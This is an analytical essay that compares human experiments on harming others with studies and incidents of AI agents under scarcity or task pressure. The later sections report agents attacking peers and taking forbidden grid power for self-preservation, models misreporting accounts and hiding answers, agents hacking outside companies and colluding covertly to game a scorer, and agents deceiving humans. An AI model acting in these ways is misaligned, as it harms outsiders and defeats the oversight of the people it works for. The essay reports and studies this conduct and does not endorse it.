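Cars kill thousands of frogs, turtles and snakes on the Long Point causeway, a road through a wildlife area beside Lake Erie in Ontario. To find out whether drivers hit some of these animals on purpose, Ashley, Kosloski and Petrie (*Incidence of Intentional Vehicle-Reptile Mortality*, 2007) put a fake turtle, a fake snake, a disposable cup or a line of grease in the center of the road, where a driver would normally miss it. Hidden observers recorded the first 500 vehicles to pass each object with no other vehicle within 250 meters.

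Of the 1,000 drivers who passed a reptile, 5.3 percent hit it, compared with 2.6 percent of those who passed the grease. Ashley and colleagues treat the 2.7-point difference as the share who hit a reptile on purpose. The cup may be a better comparison, because some people enjoy running over any small object. The reported ratios imply that about 3.2 percent of drivers hit the cup, which leaves about 2 percent who swerved because they saw an animal. Fifty of the 803 men hit a reptile, compared with 3 of the 197 women.

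Another 33 drivers, or 3.3 percent, stopped to rescue the reptile. More than 90 percent neither hit it nor helped it. But if a real turtle stayed in the center of the road until somebody deliberately helped or hurt it, the chance that this person would run it over would be about 45 percent.

Some of these drivers may have acted out of fear. Mongabay's *Drivers in Brazil will intentionally run down small animals* (2014) notes that people in many countries kill snakes on roads because they see them as a threat. The Ontario drivers also hit the snake more often than the turtle. But in the Brazilian test, drivers hit other objects as often as they hit fake snakes.

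People also seem less willing to hurt an animal when it takes more effort. *Surveying Attitudes toward Reptiles on Roads* reports on 1,500 motorists in Perth, Australia, who passed model reptiles and other objects at the side of the road. None hit a reptile on purpose, and only one motorist tried to rescue a reptile. People who answered an accompanying online survey rated their likelihood of rescuing an animal at 7 out of 10, so what people say they would do is a poor guide to whether they will harm or help an animal.

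### Ten euros for a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* explains that the mice were young and healthy but lacked the genetic traits the laboratory wanted. Participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas before they decided. The laboratory would have killed all the mice if the experiment had not taken place. The researchers bought and looked after those that participants saved, and the others were killed.

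Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took €10 and let the mouse die. Others saw a list of prices that went up to €50, and 27.1 percent of them refused even the highest, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Markets Tempt*.

Falk and Szech also set up a market in which a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they agreed, the mouse died. In this version, 72.2 percent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In a University of Bonn release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggests that traders in a large market can tell themselves that if they don't buy or sell, someone else will.

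But the people who decided alone made one decision, while the traders played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. Participants in Zurich could cancel the donation by accepting a share of 20 francs, either in a market or by deciding alone. The table gives the percentage who were willing to cancel it for 10 francs or less.

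| | One round | Ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding alone | 41.2 | 69.4 |
| Trading in a market | 41.8 | 74.5 |

Repetition significantly increased the share of people who were willing, but the market made no significant difference. Part of the increase comes from counting people as willing if they were willing in any one of the ten rounds. About 57 percent were still willing if we use each person's median price instead. Bartling and colleagues claim only that neither experiment shows that markets corrupt people, not that markets never do.

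The participants probably knew that others would disapprove. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most participants would judge someone who took the money, and 61 expected disapproval.

Nobody in Bonn needed €10 to survive, so on the strict reading of need, the experiment found a great deal of harm without need. This doesn't refute Christiano's argument that an AI would spare humans because it would lose so little by doing so. A student who saves a mouse and goes on to earn €2 million in her life has given up five millionths of her lifetime earnings, a share 5,000 times as large as the billionth of its resources that an AI might give up to spare humanity. Many of those who sold the mouse for €10 would presumably have saved it if they had only had to give up a cent.

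### Muffin, Ike and Tootsie

People who accept €10 to have a mouse killed may dislike doing it. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for people who would enjoy killing. They told psychology students that the study was about tolerance for difficult jobs and offered them four tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs received three live pill bugs in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and dropped them into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

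Of the 71 students whose choices Buckels and colleagues recorded, 26.8 percent chose to kill bugs and another 26.8 percent chose to help kill them. These figures probably overstate how much the students wanted to kill, because every alternative was unpleasant. The researchers deliberately left out a neutral task, since most people would have picked it. Some students also stopped after one or two bugs.

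The students had answered a questionnaire that measured sadism with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting." A score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, after the researchers adjusted for gender, fear of bugs and other unpleasant personality traits. Without the adjustments for gender and fear, the link was not statistically significant. The evidence about pleasure is a little stronger. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterward than those who didn't. Students with low scores showed no such difference.

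In a companion experiment, another 71 students played a game of speed against a fictitious human opponent, and winners could blast the loser with loud noise. The opponent always chose not to use the noise. Students with high sadism scores tended to increase the volume once they saw that the other player wouldn't retaliate. Some students had to do a boring task, counting letters in nonsense text, before each blast. The more sadistic ones did this more often, although the link was weak after the researchers controlled for other traits. Being harmless would not protect humans from an AGI with this trait, and might lead it to treat them worse.

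### Destroying a stranger's money

In a "joy of destruction" game, two strangers each receive some money, and each can destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. The original version, by Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), let players do this for free over several rounds. Jeon and Mago (2026) report in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* that players destroyed money 8.5 percent of the time when the victim could tell who was responsible. In another version, a random draw sometimes destroyed money too, so a player could always blame bad luck, and the rate rose to nearly 40 percent.

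In Abbink and Herrmann (2011), people played only once and could destroy the other player's money by paying one unit for every five destroyed. Ten percent did so when the victim would know who was responsible, and 25.8 percent did when the victim wouldn't. Players therefore held back partly because they cared how others saw them. Byrnes hopes that pride would restrain an AGI nobody could catch, but it did not restrain all of these players.

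*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies of this and related games, with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed money in about 30 percent of cases and took about 20 percent of what they could have. In joy-of-destruction and similar games, they destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do it.

Many players destroy money because they fear the other person, so malice doesn't explain all of it. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3 percent of those who destroyed money expected the other player to do the same to them. The rest, who expected no such loss, were about 11 percent of all players.

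Researchers can remove the fear of being attacked by letting only one player attack. Jeon and Mago describe four such experiments, in which 0, 4, 11 and 15.5 percent of players attacked a defenseless partner. In the experiment with no such attacks, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. When both players had this power, the destruction rate was 77.8 percent, mostly because people struck first in self-defense. In the experiment where 4 percent attacked a defenseless partner, about half of the players attacked when both could, but most of these chose a shield instead when the researchers offered one.

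These results fit the argument that an AGI would be most dangerous while humans could still switch it off. It would then be like a player in a two-sided game, where even people with no wish to hurt anyone often attack. A superintelligence with nothing to fear would be like the player who alone can destroy, and one that could easily protect itself would be like a player with the shield. Being safe from humans would remove the main motive for attacking them, but not whatever motive led some people to attack a defenseless partner.

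Boredom may explain some of the remaining attacks. Jeon and Mago report that giving players something else to do greatly reduced destruction, and that describing the money as the group's common property nearly eliminated it. In another experiment, 22 percent of players destroyed money, but none did after the participants had hugged. None of these percentages measures a fixed share of spiteful people in the world.

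### Herders with good and bad pasture

If need makes people harm one another only to get what they lack, scarcity should not affect how they play a game in which they gain nothing by harming others. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013) tested this in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* by running a joy-of-destruction game with 120 people in southern Namibia, nearly all of whom owned livestock. Half lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth per hectare each season, and half where it produced less than 100.

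Each person received 10 Namibian dollars and could pay 1 to destroy 5 of an anonymous neighbor's. A laborer there earned about 40 a day. Each person played only once, so nobody could retaliate. In the area with poorer pasture, 40 percent destroyed the neighbor's money, compared with 23.3 percent in the area with better pasture.

Herders in the poorer area were apparently not more afraid of their neighbors. Judging from the percentages that Prediger and colleagues report, about 15 of the 60 people in each area expected the other player to destroy their money. Of those who expected this, 93 percent in the poorer area destroyed the other player's money, compared with 69 percent in the richer area. Of those who expected no harm, 22 percent in the poorer area did so, compared with 7 percent in the richer one. But the researchers didn't reward accurate guesses, so some people may have claimed to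 expect an attack to excuse their own.

Herders in the poorer area were more willing to harm someone when nobody gained from it, but they were as willing as those in the better area to cooperate. In a second game, herders could contribute to a shared fund that benefited everyone. Those in the poorer area gave 47 percent of their money, slightly more than the 44.5 percent that those in the better area gave.

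Prediger and colleagues have good reasons to think that the pasture affected the people rather than the reverse. Soil explains the differences in plant growth, newcomers need permission to settle, and people in both areas share a language, a religion and a way of life. The journal version, *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014), links the spite to long-term exposure to scarcity. Still, the study compares only two areas, which could differ in some unmeasured way. The result has some support from Jeon and Mago, who report that Syrians in a refugee camp in Jordan destroyed more money if they lived in districts with fewer facilities.

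None of the herders was starving, so the game doesn't show what desperate people would do. Prediger and colleagues mention a case from rural Tanzania, where more elderly women were murdered after floods and droughts ruined the harvest. The killers were usually relatives, who accused the women of witchcraft. The women produced less than younger members of their poor households, so their deaths left more food for the others. Being less useful put them in greater danger when food was short, which is the opposite of what Nesov expects for humans.

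### Cruelty, consent and scarcity compared

The table reports one-time decisions where possible. The victims range from a plastic turtle to a person who loses a few coins, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Condition | Choice | What the person gained or paid | Share who did harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For nothing | Hitting a fake reptile | Gained nothing | 2.7 percent |
| For nothing | Destroying a defenseless partner's money | Gained nothing, or paid a little | 0 to 15.5 percent |
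| For nothing | Destroying money when the victim would know | Paid a little | 10 percent |
| For nothing | Destroying money when the victim wouldn't know | Paid a little | 25.8 percent |
| For a trifle | Killing bugs, or helping to | Avoided toilets and ice water | 53.6 percent |
| For a trifle | Letting a mouse die | Gained €10 | 46 percent |
| For a trifle | Canceling a leprosy operation | Gained 10 francs or less | 41.2 percent |
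| Better pasture | Destroying a neighbor's money | Paid 1 Namibian dollar | 23.3 percent |
| Poorer pasture | Destroying a neighbor's money | Paid 1 Namibian dollar | 40 percent |

Only a minority of people seem to be deliberately cruel to someone who poses no threat, but close to half will accept serious harm to another being for a small gain. On the broad reading of need, €10 is a material want, so the mouse experiment doesn't test premise 3. Only the experiments with drivers and the money games test it, and they support it for most people but not all.

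The minority who paid to destroy a stranger's money are important to the rule about when an AI spares humans. An AGI like the people who sold the mouse would place some value on human lives, but an AGI like this minority would place a negative value on them and might harm humans even if sparing them required nothing. Scarcity could make such spite more common in a humanlike AGI.

### From an average person to one mind copied many times

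All of these experiments involved small stakes, and people who destroy a neighbor's 5 dollars for fun would not necessarily do him serious harm. Many of the participants were student volunteers, and the researchers had presented the harmful choice as acceptable. An AGI could also lack the drives behind spite if its designers left them out. Tests of language models that run short of resources are more direct evidence about machines, though not about machines with human drives.

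None of these studies addresses the possibility that an AGI could be a single mind running as millions of copies. They measure how many people in a varied group will do harm. In Bonn, 46 percent of people were willing to sell a mouse, but copies of one mind would not divide in that way.

Copying one person's character into many AGIs would make a rare vice less likely to appear, but much worse if it did. Suppose 2.7 percent of Ontario drivers try to hit reptiles on the road. If engineers built 100 AGIs, each with the character of a different randomly chosen driver, the chance that at least one would try to hit reptiles is about 94 percent. If they instead made 100 copies of one randomly chosen driver, the chance would be only 2.7 percent, but then all 100 would try to hit reptiles.

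When a weakness is common among people, the main danger of copying one person is that no copy would object. Among 100 people from Bonn, about 46 would take money to let a mouse be killed and 54 would refuse, and those who refused could protest or protect the other mice. If one person were picked at random and copied 100 times, there would be a 46 percent chance that no copy refused. On average the same number of mice would die, but the chance of losing all of them would be far higher. That difference is crucial if the victims are all of humanity.

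Copies might, however, lose one of the excuses Falk describes. A trader can say that someone else will sell the mouse anyway, but a copy that knows the others will decide as it does can't say this, because if it refuses, they will too. It is unknown whether an AGI would reason this way. People, by contrast, tend to be more destructive in groups. Jeon and Mago report that in experiments with more than 10,000 participants, destruction rose from about 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could tell who was responsible.

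All this assumes that a mind makes the same choice every time. Of the 98 people in Zurich who decided alone over ten rounds, only 41 named the same price in every round. Among the other 57, 42.1 percent would accept 10 francs or less in their most generous round, and 89.5 percent would in their least generous one. Copies of one changeable person would face the same temptation in millions of different situations, and some would give in.

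Engineers could test a mind before copying it, which is not possible with people. But a mind that gave in to the temptation to harm others once in every 1,000 decisions would have a 99 percent chance of passing a ten-round test. If a million copies each faced one such decision a day, about 1,000 would give in every day.

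## What AI agents have done under scarcity and in pursuit of a task

An AI agent here is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by running programs or sending messages. Companies already run many copies of one model at once, and in July 2026 several hundred agents, most of them copies of a single model, took part in a break-in at an outside company. Such incidents, and simulations in which researchers make agents short of energy, are the most direct evidence about how machines treat others when they want something.

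This evidence bears only partly on a humanlike AGI. Today's agents don't copy the brain, and nobody has given them hunger or fear. Making energy scarce for an agent changes only a number in the text the model reads. But the models learned from human writing, which describes people fighting over food and sharing it. That makes them an early test of the second route to a humanlike AGI, in which a system picks up its motives from human behavior.

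A model may also do harm because the test gives it few other options. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak evidence for it in both. In one, which tested 16 models, a model could keep its goal only by causing harm, so the models may have been treating the test as a puzzle to solve rather than protecting themselves. Neither study tested whether models would seize resources, but other researchers have built simulations to test this.

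### Two agents with 20 units of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid with scattered sources of energy. Agents used 1 unit of energy per step when standing still and 2 when moving, and died if they ran out. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The instructions listed these options but didn't tell the agents to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced.

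In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, enough for 20 steps, and no other energy source. Killing the other agent could at best double an agent's remaining steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 percent of trials. One agent apologized to its neighbor before attacking and said it needed energy to survive.

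Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly stopped attacking once told it was in a game. It is at least as likely that the model acts out whatever kind of story the prompt suggests.

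The samples are also small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which implies about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap that wide would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time. The paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive is also doubtful, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

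In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure and warned them that the poison on the way would kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went into the poison every time, so they seem to have prioritized the task over survival.

### Taking electricity from hospitals

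The victims in that simulation were other agents. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested whether agents would harm humans. Four copies of one model tried to survive for 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The researchers told the agents that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it harmed humans and was forbidden.

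In the poorest of three settings, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5, and the battery holds exactly enough to cover everyone's shortage. In the other two, agents start with 15 or 30 units and can survive without taking anything. The table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents used the grid, for six of the 11 models.

| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 15 units | Start with 10 units |
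| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 |

Scarcity made some models behave worse, as it did the Namibian herders. But average harm in the richest setting was still 78 percent of that in the poorest, so most of the harm remained when the agents no longer needed to cause it. Four Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that began with 120 units between them and needed only 50 took about 247 more from the grid.

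This is evidence against premise 3 of the argument from need, at least on the strict reading. The agents were only trying to get the humans' electricity, so they harmed the humans by displacing them, not by exploiting them.

The result also has an innocent explanation. Mohammadi and Yavari told every agent that its primary goal was to survive, and some agents misjudged how much power that would take. On the fifth turn, one agent with 16 units called its power "dangerously low", although it could need at most nine of them from then on. A superintelligence wouldn't make that mistake. But it might still want a large reserve if it were unsure about the future.

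In the poorest setting, agents running the most restrained models refused to harm humans but also failed to cooperate with one another. Only 45 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and 40 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents survived, though all of them could have lived if each had drawn 2.5 units from the battery.

Instructions also changed how often agents used the grid. In one version, Mohammadi and Yavari told agents that they would feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing power. In the poorest setting, Gemini 2.0 Flash then used the grid 8.5 times, down from 36.0, but Qwen 2.5 72B still used it 20.8 times, down from 31.3. Some agents planned to take the power and then make up for it by sharing.

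In another version, an agent received a message about its guilt only after it had used the grid. Qwen's average fell to 6.9, and to 3.9, or about one offense per agent, when the agents also kept a record of past guilt. This guilt is very different from the pride and sympathy that Byrnes hopes to build into an AGI, because it is a line of text that the next user can leave out.

### Faked profits and hidden answers

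In the simulation *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up their energy by producing text, so an agent that reasons at length shortens its life. Each day the agents advise one another before they act. When they were competing, some gave self-serving advice.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a company's accounts and told them they would be dismissed after repeated losses. All four reported accurately in two profitable years. In the first year of losses, they reported a false profit in 35 percent of runs, and by the third year in 70 percent. They often altered the underlying data too, and three of the four models denied it afterward. But the models had no loss to hide in the profitable years, so comparing those years with the loss-making ones can't show whether they lied to avoid dismissal or to please the board.

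Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas in which the model could preserve itself only by doing something unethical or harmful. Each model had to write one answer for users and another, supposedly hidden, that would guide its actions. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its public answers and 92.7 percent of its hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 1.5 percent of its public answers and 2.9 percent of its hidden ones, and refused to answer about a third of the time.

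Asking a model for a secret answer suggests that it should differ from the public one, as it would in a novel, so GPT-5-Chat's 92.7 percent is probably weak evidence of what it would do at work. The differences between models are more informative, because all the models received the same request. In all these simulations, the choice of model affected the amount of harm at least as much as scarcity did. We therefore can't claim that every system trained on human text has learned the same general response to need.

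### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit known flaws in software. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI at first said the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test. The agents were under no threat of starvation or dismissal.

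METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI and reached a different conclusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they got the answers. They hoped records held by Hugging Face would help them get past this check.

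As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone. A false belief was enough to cause the harm, as it was with China's sparrows.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Those 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others probably never found the messages. Among the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. At least one agent refused because it thought the activity was malicious, so copies of one mind do not always act alike.

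METR reports that the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. This looks more like the familiar human failing of being loyal to a group without comparable concern for outsiders than like a survival instinct.

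In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, even while they tried to hide evidence from the scorer. Greenblatt and METR inferred motives from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not fully explain the agents' actions. Greenblatt and METR also relied on AI to sort through much of the material, and OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate.

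### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behavior in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

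In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it can't say to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing body disclosed more cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts described that day succeeded. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organizations during tests.

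### What kind of harm this was

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no use for the people who work there and weren't competing with them for land or electricity. They were trying to get a passing score, which isn't a material need even in the broad sense. The trouble they caused people was a side effect that they neither sought nor allowed to stop them, as when a farmer's well drains a marsh. Unlike the farmer, though, they deliberately broke into systems they knew belonged to someone else.

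The software project case is closer to exploitation. The agent needed an approval that only certain people could give, and tried to get it by deceiving one of them, a maintainer. The maintainer was at risk of harm because he or she was useful to the agent, as Nesov would expect.

A rival explanation is that badly prepared tests caused all this behavior. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behavior and had given the agents open internet access. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. Similarly, at OpenAI, most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks.

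Faulty tests explain a good deal about when the agents misbehaved. An impossible task is a kind of scarcity, since the agent runs out of legitimate ways to reach its goal, and scarcity also made several models behave worse in the simulations. But AISI found the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. Faulty tests also can't explain why agents at OpenAI went ahead with something they had recognized as unethical. People will give AGIs impossible tasks by mistake too, so a safe AGI would have to behave safely even when it can't complete its task.

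Both incidents count against premise 3, because the agents attacked outsiders without any material need. They treated other people's property and trust as means to finish a task. This doesn't suggest that the agents were cruel, but a superintelligence that pursued its task in the same way could harm humans even if it had all the energy it wanted.

### Agents that hire people

Humans are still useful to AI agents, which can't do physical work themselves and often need a human to vouch for them, so Nesov's claim that humanity won't be useful to AI isn't yet true. In 2023, OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the errand service TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep programs off a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

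Agents can now hire people more openly through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, to pick up packages, take photographs or attend events in person. Early on, far more people offered to work than agents had jobs for, which left workers little bargaining power.

In 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. It chose the goods, set the prices and arranged for people from the testing company Andon Labs to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The humans took advantage of the agent more than it did of them, with Anthropic's employees talking it into discounts. The agent lost money, partly because of these discounts and because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

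A later model behaved more ruthlessly under tougher instructions. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending business in which it had told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to make money. The model promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, lied to suppliers, and arranged with competitors to keep prices high. The people it cheated were simulated, but it depended on them for its income.

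These cases suggest that until robots can replace human workers, agents will pay people for some things and deceive them for others, depending on which works better and what their instructions allow. Payment is safer for the workers, because they can turn down a job. But someone who picks up a package for a stranger may not know what it is for, and an agent that hires a different person for each errand loses little if one of them is harmed. Sugar planters who could easily buy replacements likewise had little reason to look after the people they enslaved.

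The electricians and technicians who keep data centers running would be much harder to replace, so an agent would have more reason to treat them well until robots could do the repairs.
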